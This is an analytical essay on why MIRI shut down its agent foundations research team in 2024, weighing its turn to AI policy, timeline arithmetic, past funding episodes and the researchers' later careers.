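MIRI's leaders thought that smarter-than-human AI would probably arrive before agent foundations could do much good. They had also begun to see a better chance of persuading governments to stop AI companies from building it. They made most of this case in January 2024, when Bourgon set out MIRI's three objectives. The case explains well enough why research stopped being MIRI's top priority, but not why a small team that MIRI could afford had to leave altogether. The evidence on that comes from what MIRI's staff said later and from the options its leaders turned down.

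### The case for changing course

For most of its history, MIRI preferred a technical solution to a political one because an international ban on dangerous AI looked hard to agree on and enforce. MIRI wrote in January 2024 that until recently it had much more hope in alignment research, even though that research had made little progress. By April, according to Stewart, MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful that governments would agree to hold back the most advanced AI for a very long time.

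MIRI's leaders had been losing hope in alignment research since the 2017 programme failed. They judged that people understood far too little about how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress relative to what the job required. They thought most of the field was working on side issues or assuming the hard parts away.

Then OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind early versions of ChatGPT. Some people at MIRI found them more impressive than they had expected. MIRI's leaders already thought time was short, but after seeing the new models, some of them found it more plausible that developers could build AI capable of destroying the world with few or no new algorithms.

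The evidence for more hope in governments came almost entirely from 2023:

- In February Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he published his article in *TIME*. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI had not expected so many non-specialists to react so reasonably.
- Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, spoke publicly about the danger.
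- The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war.
- Bourgon took part in one of the US Senate's forums on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday, while senators and their staff took notes.

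These events are good evidence that people would listen to MIRI but much weaker evidence that governments would act, since none of the events was a law or a treaty. MIRI called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

If governments wouldn't agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later. If policymakers weren't yet ready to listen, groundwork done now might still be useful after an AI disaster that people survived.

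MIRI was therefore comparing two approaches that were both unlikely to work, and nobody could measure the odds of either. A reader who accepted nearly everything MIRI wrote about the danger, but had slightly more hope for theoretical research or slightly less for government action, could reach the opposite conclusion about where MIRI should put its effort.

### How much did timing matter?

In the autumn of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can. Their median answer was 9 years. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one researcher who answered 52.

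To estimate how such a forecast affects slow research, suppose the chance that AGI arrives is the same every year, as long as it hasn't arrived already. A median of 9 years then means that the probability of still being without AGI halves every 9 years, or about a 7% chance of arrival each year. After t years, the probability that AGI hasn't arrived is 2^(−t/9).

Suppose, for illustration, that agent foundations needs 15 more years. The research would then finish before AGI with probability 2^(−15/9), or about 0.31. If the median time to AGI were 20 years instead of 9, the probability would be 2^(−15/20), or about 0.59. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths of research.

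| Years the research needs | Chance of finishing first if the AGI median is 9 years | Chance of finishing first if the AGI median is 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 84% |
| 10 | 46% | 71% |
| 15 | 31% | 59% |
| 30 | 10% | 35% |
| 50 | 2% | 18% |

Shorter AI timelines hurt long research projects the most. When the median estimate for advanced AI's arrival drops from 20 years away to 9, a five-year project loses about a fifth of its chance of finishing first, while a thirty-year project loses nearly three-quarters. MIRI had always presented agent foundations as groundwork for later engineering, so shorter timelines hurt it more than research that could be useful within a year or two.

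The calculation is rough. It treats the median answer among MIRI's researchers as one person's 50% mark, though the two can differ, and it assumes that the yearly chance of AGI is constant, which is probably wrong. The larger problem is that finishing first was only part of what MIRI's leaders had to judge.

The figures in the table hold only if the research is certain to succeed given enough time. If it has only a 10% chance even then, the 31% falls to about 3% and the 59% to about 6%. For someone who thinks it has no chance, the date of AGI makes no difference.

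Yudkowsky was close to that position. In a remark quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he wrote that he no longer expected civilisation as it stands to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought people would have to become more intelligent first, because existing institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. For someone who believed this, expecting AGI as late as 2060 would not have been enough reason to continue agent foundations research.

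Soares was pessimistic for a different reason. In an earlier essay, which Bensinger quoted in the same discussion, he called alignment a fairly normal scientific problem, perhaps somewhat trickier than others that people have solved. He had little hope because almost nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, and he expected most people to see the need only when it was too late. But by January 2024 he and Yudkowsky agreed that people should stop attempting alignment at their present level of intelligence, find ways to enhance the human mind, and leave the problem to their more intelligent successors. One possible form of enhancement was "uploading", or running a copy of a human mind on a computer.

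Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, thought it was probably too sure that alignment was out of reach, just as it had once been too sure that it could solve the problem quickly. He put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about one half, which he thought was more than enough to justify something like a pause in AI development. One can therefore support MIRI's policy without sharing its leaders' despair about research.

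**Whether progress is gradual.** Another critic in that discussion thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, and perhaps much sooner. He counted only 10 to 20 people who had ever developed original approaches, and said many of them shared the same basic assumptions. He compared them to nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades searching for the ether because they assumed that something in the universe must be at absolute rest, until Einstein dropped the assumption. The critic argued that conceptual progress often looks like no progress at all until someone suddenly makes sense of the problem.

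Suppose the research has a constant yearly chance of a breakthrough instead of taking a fixed time. If the median time to AGI is m years and the median time to a breakthrough is r years, the breakthrough comes first with probability m/(m + r). With m = 9 and r = 15, that is 9/24, or about 0.38, slightly higher than before. With r = 30, it is 9/39, or about 0.23, more than twice the 10% in the table. Research that looks far too slow as a steady project can therefore be a reasonable bet if it might succeed suddenly.

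Physicists had experimental evidence that something was wrong with the ether, and agent foundations has few equivalents, which weakens the comparison with physics. Einstein is also a famous case because he succeeded. Someone choosing examples from the history of science will remember him more easily than the people who thought hard about a problem for thirty years and made no progress.

If governments immediately halted development of the most advanced AI for ten years while researchers carried on, a fifteen-year project would finish only five years after the halt ended, and its chance of finishing before AGI would rise from 31% to 68%. But if a halt has a 5% chance of happening, the project's overall chance is about 33%, and doubling the chance of a halt to 10% raises it only to about 35%.

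On this view, campaigning for a halt does little for agent foundations unless it makes a halt much more likely, whereas closing the research removes the benefit entirely. MIRI's case for policy must therefore rest on a halt's other benefits. A halt would give time to every approach to alignment, including ones nobody has thought of, and to people trying to enhance human intelligence. If MIRI is right about the danger, it would also prevent AI from killing everyone while it lasted.

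### Wrong, too slow, or less promising than something else?

An organisation might drop a line of research because it thinks the research is mistaken or too slow, or because it has something better to do. MIRI's reason matters to others who might fund or do the work. If agent foundations is mistaken, other funders should drop it too. If it is too slow for a world with AGI in nine years, someone who expects AGI in forty could reasonably fund it. If MIRI merely had a better use for its own staff, another organisation could take over the work with MIRI's approval.

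MIRI's statements contain little evidence that its leaders thought the research was wrong. When MIRI announced the team's departure in June 2024, it said Soares and Yudkowsky's reason was pessimism about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". It didn't criticise the team's questions or the quality of its answers. The announcement also praised the team, but this is weak evidence because organisations are usually polite to people who are leaving. Better evidence comes from Abram Demski, one of the researchers, who recalls in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that several people at MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same research. They probably wouldn't have done so if they had thought it was a dead end.

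The claim that the research was too slow has much stronger support, because MIRI made it directly. But the announcement's wording fits two different beliefs. One is that agent foundations would succeed in, say, thirty years if AGI took that long to arrive. The other, which Yudkowsky holds, is that people as they are now could not do the work in any period worth planning for.

MIRI also said that policy and communications were the most promising way to serve its mission. But an organisation can change its top priority and still keep a small team working on something else. MIRI could have done so, since it still had just over two years of reserves five months after the team left (MIRI, 2024).

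The closure is more surprising given MIRI's earlier standards. Before the change of strategy, a MIRI employee explained that the institute had two thresholds for alignment ideas. If an idea offered even "a tiny scrap of hope" and wasn't already well funded, MIRI would make sure it got funding, at MIRI or elsewhere. If an idea offered significant hope, MIRI would make it the focus of the whole organisation. Several ideas met the lower threshold at the time, but none met the higher one. MIRI was then supporting agent foundations, which presumably met the lower threshold. By June 2024, either MIRI's leaders had lost more hope in the research or MIRI had raised its threshold.

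Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gave the fullest explanation in his replies to readers of the June newsletter on LessWrong. He said that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to want to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI's main aims were now to make a halt more likely and to help the world understand the situation, in case that led someone to a better idea. It remained open to alignment research, other work, and projects that would be valuable with or without a pause, if they were promising and suited MIRI.

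Agent foundations did not meet MIRI's standard, though MIRI had not ruled out research of that kind. One reader asked Bensinger whether a project had to be good enough that anyone ought to prioritise it, or whether MIRI was being unusually strict because it no longer thought alignment research was the most important thing to work on. Under a strict standard, MIRI could close a team it would have been glad to see someone else fund, and Bensinger's view of the team suggests that this is roughly what happened.

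His word "aggregate" also suggests that the decision depended on the combined judgement of several people. If Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon still had their separate research budgets in June 2024, none of them was willing to spend enough of his budget on agent foundations to keep the team.

### The options MIRI turned down

MIRI's senior leaders considered at least two ways of keeping the researchers. The team could have changed its focus, or it could have become an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with MIRI providing a legal home and handling donations earmarked for the group. MIRI already did this for AI Impacts. MIRI announced that parting ways "made the most sense" but did not explain what was wrong with either alternative.

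The dissenting footnote to the January strategy shows what a change of focus might have looked like. It is signed only "Lisa", but its author is almost certainly Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, since Bourgon thanks her by her full name for her thoughts on the post. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy and communications in the short term, but she wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and do more technical work that could help regulators, such as research on safety standards and how to measure whether a system meets them. She thought the agent foundations team's experience could help produce theoretical frameworks for this work.

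Thiergart also disagreed with her colleagues about MIRI's audience. She thought MIRI would do more good by aiming strong technical arguments at regulators, scientific advisers to governments and decision-makers at AI companies than by making philosophical arguments to the general public. She expected more from a scientific consensus about the risks, and from influence on the companies, than from major new regulation in the next one to three years.

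Her footnote argued that MIRI should remain a research organisation but do different research, so it was not quite a defence of agent foundations as it stood. By the spring she was working on the new technical governance team, so MIRI did adopt part of what she wanted. It didn't take up her suggestion about agent foundations, or at least found no version of it that suited both the team and the institute. Someone who has spent years on self-trust and logical uncertainty may not be the best person to write safety standards, and may not want to.

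MIRI's refusal of fiscal sponsorship is more revealing, because sponsorship would have cost it very little money. The researchers would have had to raise their own salaries. MIRI would have done their accounts and payroll and taken legal responsibility for the project, and sponsors often cover such costs by keeping a small percentage of what a project raises. Sponsorship would have been an obvious solution if the team's cost had been the only problem, so the refusal suggests that MIRI's leaders had other reasons.

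Money could still have played a smaller part. A sponsored team might have asked MIRI's donors for support just as MIRI was preparing to ask them, and MIRI might have felt obliged to help if the team ran short of money. But independent researchers can approach the same donors, so separating from the team wouldn't have removed the competition.

There may also have been a practical obstacle, because a sponsored project needs someone to lead it and raise money for it. In the discussion of the June newsletter, a supporter who was helping the researchers find a new home wrote that they had not yet settled on a leadership structure or an agenda. Another reader didn't think they should try very hard to agree on an agenda, and preferred an umbrella organisation for people pursuing their own ideas. That might be a good way to do theory, but MIRI would have found it harder to sponsor as a single project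 than a group with a director and a plan.

The supporter at first thought the closure was "a really bad move" and wrote an open letter against it, which he never published. He changed his mind after talking with the team. The researchers could raise money, control their budget and choose their problems in their own organisation, without depending on leaders who had little hope for the work. This is a good argument for leaving an unsympathetic employer but a weaker one against sponsorship, which can leave a project to run itself. Still, the researchers might reasonably have wanted to separate more completely.

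### Is a halt any use without the research?

The closure puzzled some readers because MIRI was asking the world for more time. One of them argued that the benefit of a pause depends on what people do with it, and wondered why MIRI wouldn't at least sponsor research on problems it thought people would eventually have to solve. Even if the plan was to wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up and solve alignment, those children would do better if they inherited as much useful work as possible. Another reader argued that the goal should be to maximise the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights, so a longer delay doesn't help if that rate is zero.

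Bensinger answered the charge that MIRI was asking for time it had no idea how to use by pointing out that it still sponsored some alignment research. MIRI also doesn't have to do all the research itself. It can campaign for the halt while universities and other nonprofits work on alignment.

That division of labour works only if other people do the research. Few people had worked on foundational questions, and MIRI was parting with several of those who had. If MIRI wanted the subject to be well developed when a halt began, sponsorship was a cheap way to help. The objection therefore applies more strongly to MIRI's decision not to host the team than to its decision to stop paying for it.

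It also applies to the leaders' preferred solution. Several readers asked why MIRI didn't fund human intelligence enhancement if Soares and Yudkowsky believed that this had to come first. One reply was that it would probably make more sense for MIRI to encourage others to do it. MIRI was choosing the part of the job it thought it could do best, which in 2024 was persuading people to stop, rather than simply funding whatever it thought would eventually solve the problem.

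The supporter who had written the open letter gave another reason to continue the research, which was that he expected a period in which AI could help with alignment and wanted agent foundations to be ready for it. If AI can do in months what takes mathematicians years, the fifteen years in the earlier calculation could become much shorter, provided that somebody has already worked out which theorems are worth proving. MIRI's researchers had long doubted that people could trust AI to do alignment research. But a proof is one of the easier things to check, even if its author is unreliable, though it is much harder to decide whether the theorem describes the right problem.

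### Other explanations

MIRI's stated reasons are coherent, and nothing in its accounts contradicts them. But MIRI chose which reasons to publish, and other influences may also have contributed to its decision.

The most important reason is probably that the team depended on Soares and Yudkowsky. They had set it up and sponsored it inside MIRI, so it was in a weak position once they lost hope, however much other colleagues admired the work. There had been signs of this in 2021 and 2022, when MIRI kept the team at the same size and made no effort to expand it.

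Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, made remarks that fit this explanation when he answered a sceptical reader during MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. He stressed that he was giving his own opinion. He called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become basic to discussions of agency in AI. He said the large research push that ended around 2020 had also been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He was helping to raise money, so he had a reason to present MIRI's past favourably, but he also admitted to an expensive failure.

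Sabien said that projects at MIRI survive because particular people champion them, and he thought a project has almost no chance unless somebody with a clear and ambitious vision owns it. Leaders ask whether something is worth doing and then look for the resources, which are usually available. In an organisation that works this way, a project's survival depends much more on powerful supporters than on money, and agent foundations lost its supporters while it still had funding.

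This completes MIRI's explanation. Soares and Yudkowsky stopped wanting the research because of their pessimism, and that was enough to end it because the team depended on them. At a university, a tenured theorist could have carried on for decades after the head of department lost interest.

The team may also have been a poor fit for MIRI's new public role. MIRI was about to tell governments that nobody knew how to make superintelligence safe or was likely to find out in time. One reader thought advocacy and agent foundations were so different that they would do better apart, since MIRI could then take more risks and be more controversial without affecting the researchers. Another joked that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should perhaps change its name, since it was calling for a worldwide ban on machine intelligence research.

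But MIRI never said that the research embarrassed it or confused its message. It kept doing a small amount of alignment research in-house, and Thiergart had argued that more technical work would make MIRI more persuasive. A poor fit might have made the separation easier to accept, but there is little sign that it was the cause.

MIRI might instead have been short of management time. In early 2024 it had a fairly new chief executive and was building two teams, and it spent much of the first half of the year deciding what to do with a third. A team with no clear leader, doing work that few people can evaluate, needs a lot of its managers' time relative to its budget. This would explain why MIRI turned down an arrangement that would have cost it little money. This is a guess, though, and MIRI's experience with AI Impacts should have made a second sponsored project easier to run.

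MIRI was also unusually willing to abandon its own traditions, and had changed its main work several times since 2000. Bourgon wrote that if a belief or strategy associated with MIRI turned out to be wrong, MIRI should drop it. MIRI did not consider its reputation or history a good reason to keep agent foundations, though many organisations would have.

Finally, public influence may have attracted MIRI's leaders. For years MIRI had written mainly for a small technical audience, and its main research programme had failed with little public notice. In 2023 its founder had the most visited page at *TIME* and its chief executive was discussing doomsday with senators. Anyone might find that more rewarding than another year of theory, and might overestimate how much good it was doing. MIRI's evidence for its new strategy was largely that people had paid attention to it, and this sort of bias would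 lead its leaders to give such evidence too much weight.

MIRI's leaders lost faith in research before they became famous, so fame probably wasn't the cause. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on the 2017 programme by the end of 2020, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky already considered the situation "incredibly grim". The public attention came more than a year later. Soares also seems to have believed long before 2024 that little time was left, so he probably didn't invent short timelines that year to justify closing a team. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he stopped saving for retirement around 2016 because he expects AI to kill everyone, and that he now thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

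Short timelines can't fully explain the withdrawal, because if Soares was already so worried in 2016, he supported agent foundations for about eight years while believing that time might be short. MIRI's timelines have also stayed broadly similar since the closure. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

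Between 2020 and 2023, MIRI had little hope for its agent foundations research but kept the team while it had no better plan. By 2024 it had one, and it had also seen GPT-4 and changed its chief executive. These changes came so close together that it is impossible to tell from MIRI's public statements how much each contributed to the closure. But the later arrival of a better plan explains why the team lasted as long as it did, which pessimism about the research does not.

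## Had money changed MIRI's research before?

The closest comparison with 2024 is MIRI's own past. In 2016 an important funder doubted its research and gave it much less than it could have used. In 2017 its income more than doubled, and in 2021 it more than tripled. Soares ran MIRI throughout, so a change of leader can't explain what MIRI did each time.

### A sceptical funder in 2016

In September 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, the largest grant MIRI had received until then. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had reservations about agent foundations.

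Those reservations came from a long review. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and sought opinions from four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

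The advisers generally didn't think solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to making AI safer. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They were also unimpressed by MIRI's progress. Open Philanthropy summarised their view by comparing the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. But it called its judgement of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

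In its reply, MIRI (2016) accepted many of the criticisms as reasonable, but pointed out that two papers the reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction, which it had not yet published. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* also attributes part of the disagreement to MIRI's pessimism about aligning advanced AI without methods more principled than machine learning. MIRI's researchers also expected to have more time. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), their combined estimate still put a medium-to-high probability on AGI not arriving by 2035. They could therefore accept much of what the advisers thought about short timelines and still consider the research worthwhile.

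If funding shapes research agendas, we would expect MIRI to have moved from agent foundations towards machine learning. Open Philanthropy had come close to telling it to do so. To renew its support after two years, Open Philanthropy would probably need a stronger case for agent foundations, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

MIRI did plan to spend about half its research time on machine learning that autumn, but it had announced the new agenda on 4 May, four months before Open Philanthropy published its criticism. Jessica Taylor led the work, with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. In the announcement, MIRI (2016) wrote that recent progress in deep learning made it worth asking what would happen if similar techniques produced AGI. One of the agenda's eight problems was how to teach a system a concept without the system drifting towards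 odd cases. For instance, a machine that learns to make burritos from 100 good examples shouldn't start making extremely small ones because they are cheaper. In its plans for the following year, MIRI (2016) also gave the reason that the agenda might encourage machine learning researchers to work on alignment.

The dates don't completely rule out the funder's influence. The May announcement thanked Christiano for many of the initial ideas, and Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for valuable discussion. These were the four people who advised Open Philanthropy. MIRI also designed the agenda to help most if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew out of existing machine learning, and the advisers thought agent foundations least useful in that case. MIRI may well have known their views in May. But they were AI researchers with ideas of their own, and could have persuaded MIRI even if no grant had been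 at stake.

MIRI's next actions are better evidence. According to its *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI reduced its work on the machine learning agenda in 2017 because the problems seemed less tractable than those on its other agendas. In the spring Taylor was already working with two of MIRI's theorists on a problem closer to agent foundations. By July she and LaVictoire had left, and MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced four new full-time researchers, including Demski and Herreshoff. It isn't clear whether the departures caused the reduction or resulted from it. Either way, while still hoping for a renewal, MIRI cut back the work its funder was more likely to welcome.

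Open Philanthropy increased its support anyway. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine learning researcher it trusted had written a very positive review of logical induction. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more favourable to agent foundations, though its advisers were still sceptical on balance. MIRI had by then given up most of its move towards machine learning.

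MIRI's leaders eventually reached a conclusion much like the advisers'. In 2024 they decided agent foundations was too slow for the time they thought was left. By then they had seen eight more years of progress in deep learning, and Open Philanthropy was no longer funding them.

### The boom of 2017

MIRI's contributions rose from $2.3 million in 2016 to $5.8 million in 2017. About 42% of the 2017 money came in cryptocurrency, including $1.01 million from an anonymous investor and $764,970 from Buterin. Without the cryptocurrency, MIRI would have raised about $3.4 million, still one and a half times the 2016 total.

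The cryptocurrency gifts were close to a funding shock, because the boom in the price of ether had little to do with the quality of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy's grant depended on a judgement of that research, so it wasn't close to one.

MIRI's spending followed its income with a delay. Tax returns collected by ProPublica show that it spent $2.1 million in 2017, $3.7 million in 2018, $6.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Not all of this growth went to research. MIRI had expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, and exceeded that mainly because it relocated staff and took precautions during the pandemic.

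Most of the growth came as MIRI hired engineers for its 2017 programme. If money caused the programme, the money should have come first. The order of events was different:

- **Around 2015:** Benya Fallenstein began work on a predecessor of the new research. Soares was considering alternative approaches at about the same time, one of which inspired part of the programme.
- **April 2017:** MIRI announced that it would explore new research directions and was hiring software engineers. It expected to spend only $2.1 million to $2.5 million that year.
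- **30 May 2017:** The anonymous investor's $1.01 million arrived. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) calls it a surprise.
- **October 2017:** Open Philanthropy recommended its $3.75 million grant.
- **December 2017:** MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten more research staff in two years, most of them software engineers.

In April MIRI said it had changed its priorities because its senior staff had come to think AGI might arrive sooner. They thought so partly because AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, had beaten the best human Go players without any big conceptual breakthrough. This was a reason to favour research that could produce results sooner and that suited AI resembling existing machine learning.

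The new money made it easier for MIRI to act on an idea it already had. In 2015, MIRI had told donors that it would like to explore several research programmes once it could support a larger team. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, wrote that the previous year's fundraising had gone well enough for MIRI to try new approaches while continuing the existing ones. With an income of $2 million a year, MIRI might have tried the same ideas with two or three people.

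Money had a much clearer effect on the programme's size. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI set three targets for its donors. The lowest, $625,000, would pay for its growth plans in 2018, and the next, $850,000, would also cover 2019. With $1.25 million, if hiring went well, MIRI could add people about twice as quickly or pay new researchers more. It passed all three targets. It also spent more than its forecasts of $2.8 million for 2018 and $3.5 million for 2019, exceeding the 2019 forecast by over 70%.

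The choice of research also affected how much money MIRI could use. In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop putting extra time into fundraising, and MIRI would spend any money beyond that on prizes for solving open problems. Agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician, and MIRI couldn't get many more of them by offering more jobs. The new programme could use good engineers from many backgrounds. By the end of 2017, MIRI no longer expected to run out of important work for new staff.

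This suggests a weaker version of the idea that agendas follow money, in which money favours ideas that can make use of it but doesn't supply them. Agent foundations could occupy most of MIRI at $2 million a year, but at $6 million a programme that could employ engineers was bound to become larger. Agent foundations didn't shrink as a result. Soares described it as a continuing major focus, and MIRI was still hiring for it.

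### More money in 2021, and less spending

In 2017 MIRI had both more money and a new line of research that excited its leaders, so either could have caused its growth. In 2021 it received the largest gifts in its history just after its leaders had lost hope in that research, which makes 2021 the clearest test of the three. If money drives agendas, the gifts should have revived the programme, or at least paid for a replacement of similar size. If leaders' beliefs matter more, MIRI should have left much of the money unspent.

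MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021 and saved the money. Its spending fell from $6.8 million that year to $5.3 million in 2022. The table compares this with what happened after the 2017 boom.

| | After 2017 | After 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in contributions from the year before | $3.6M | $18.1M |
| Change in yearly spending one year later | +$1.5M | −$1.5M |
| Change in yearly spending two years later | +$3.9M | +$0.1M |
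| Leaders' view of the 2017 programme | Excited | "Largely failed" |

The gifts also came too late to cause the retreat, and they didn't reverse it. MIRI announced the retreat on 21 December 2020 and the gifts on 13 May 2021, one day after Buterin's arrived. A shortage of money didn't cause the retreat either. In December 2020, *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* (2020) described MIRI's funding situation as "good". MIRI had decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter, and still expected to spend $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021.

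The yearly limits on the larger gift didn't force this cut. MIRI might have wanted to make the money last, but it already had enough in reserve for several years of spending.

The $1.5 million fall in spending exaggerates how much the research shrank, because salaries accounted for only about $0.4 million of it. But even if MIRI had kept every researcher, anyone who thinks agendas follow money would still have to explain why a gift of this size didn't lead to growth.

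MIRI didn't use the money to expand agent foundations either, although this was now the healthier of its two research programmes. Suitable mathematicians may still have been hard to find, but MIRI's leaders also had too little hope in the work to make expanding it a priority.

The gifts may have influenced MIRI in a less obvious way, by making research easier to abandon. In December 2020 MIRI had put off making its case to donors until its plans were "more solid", and the gifts allowed it to go on without a settled plan for another two years. An institute that had to raise $6 million every year might have needed to keep a programme it could describe to donors, even if its leaders no longer believed in it.

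Money wasn't enough to keep the 2017 programme going, but this episode can't show whether a severe loss of income would have ended it if its leaders had remained hopeful.

### The end of Open Philanthropy's support

MIRI came closest to losing a major funder when Open Philanthropy's grants stopped. Until then the grants had been growing. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2.65 million over two years, on top of the 2017 grant. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded another $7.7 million over two years. This award and what remained of the 2019 grant covered roughly 60% of the budgets that MIRI (2020) predicted for 2020 and 2021.

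That was a surprisingly large share, because Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding. It didn't want the organisations it supported to depend on it too heavily, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). But $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was meant to come from a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Without Delo's part, the share comes to almost exactly half. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders supplied the money, according to an update to MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

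Neither organisation seems to have explained publicly why no further grant followed. In 2020 Open Philanthropy saw the arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as it had before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. There are at least three plausible reasons for stopping. MIRI had scaled back the main research programme that the grant was supporting. It also had large reserves by the end of 2021, when the grant was due to run out, so it had little need for more. And Open Philanthropy may have had doubts about MIRI itself, since it had complained in 2016 that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered, or whether MIRI asked for another grant.

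The end of the grants can't have caused the retreat of 2020, because Open Philanthropy was then paying for more than half of MIRI's budget. It may have contributed to MIRI's low income in the years before the agent foundations team left. Moskovitz, who had provided most of Open Philanthropy's money when MIRI was mainly a research institute, supported MIRI again with $10 million in 2026, after it had turned to policy and communications.

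## What did the researchers do when MIRI stopped paying them?

MIRI's leaders chose to stop supporting agent foundations in June 2024, and the researchers lost their salaries involuntarily. For them, this was close to a funding shock, though not a perfect one, because Soares and Yudkowsky's opinion of the research caused it. The researchers' own reasons for doing the work had not suddenly changed, so their later careers give some idea of whether people change subject when they lose funding.

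In 2026, three of the researchers began working together again on agent foundations at Resolution, a new nonprofit. If research followed money, they would have moved to something easier to fund, such as prosaic alignment.

### Who was on the team

MIRI named only Scott Garrabrant when it announced the departures. Abram Demski has written that he was on the team from 2017 to 2024. MIRI's website has profiles of Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who both worked on logical uncertainty and decision theory. Eisenstat was probably still on the team at the end, but it is less clear whether Benson-Tilsen was.

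| Researcher | Topic at MIRI | Income after June 2024 | Topic after | Stated reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | Logical induction, Cartesian frames | Unclear until he joined Resolution | Agent foundations | No change of field |
| Demski | Self-trust, decision theory | Small donations, a private donor and grants, then Resolution | Self-trust, with less decision theory | To model something closer to what AI companies do |
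| Eisenstat | Logical uncertainty, decision theory | Grants, then Resolution | How minds form concepts | None known |
| Benson-Tilsen | Logical uncertainty, decision theory | Unclear | Human genetics | Unclear |

The exception is Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes technology that would let parents influence their children's genes. Soares and Yudkowsky also favoured enhancing human intelligence, so he may have moved for a reason like theirs rather than for money.

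### Demski's search for money

Demski spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on MIRI's discussions about the team's future, and then more of it on grant applications and job hunting. By 8 August, just over a month after losing his job, he still had no funding. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that, for his own sanity, he was mostly going to stop worrying about it and get back to research.

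He also set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters pay someone every month. He thought it would be nicer to get money from many people who valued his work than to keep justifying it in grant applications. One reader urged him to offer a $10,000-a-month option, because nobody can choose an option that isn't listed. The page soon brought in about $2,000 a month.

Demski drafted a grant request for December 2024 and later posted it on Manifund, a website that raises money for charitable projects. He asked for $144,000 for the year, including $19,200 for health insurance. The remaining $124,800 came to $60 an hour. He thought he could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere, so he was willing to give up at least 40% of his potential pay to continue. He thought he could live on a total of $100,000 with some compromises, though his office already took up half his bedroom.

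Patreon would have covered about a sixth of his request. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave him $10,000 while it was considering his application, but then turned him down. The Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker in AI safety, had not given him a definite answer. He postponed his public appeal because he had found a private donor, from whom he expected $100,000. It still took him and the donor about six months, and some legal fees, to work out how to transfer the money.

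In the request, he estimated a 75% chance that he would spend at least 60% of his time on self-trust over the next year, and a 75% chance that he would spend at least 30% on nearer-term ideas about language models. He warned donors that he might change his mind. He also wrote that work this abstract often takes decades to find an application, and that it might come too late.

But he thought too few people were working on it. As far as he knew, he was the only person still studying when an agent can trust its successor, apart from the students he planned to teach. His former colleagues had moved on to other questions, though not necessarily because of the closure.

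### Against secret research

Demski did change how he worked. He said highly secretive work at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out. He still thought some research should be secret, roughly the kind that could make AI dangerously capable, but he found it hard to see how secret work could do the world much good. People at MIRI assumed that if they came up with something good enough, something would happen, but he never understood what.

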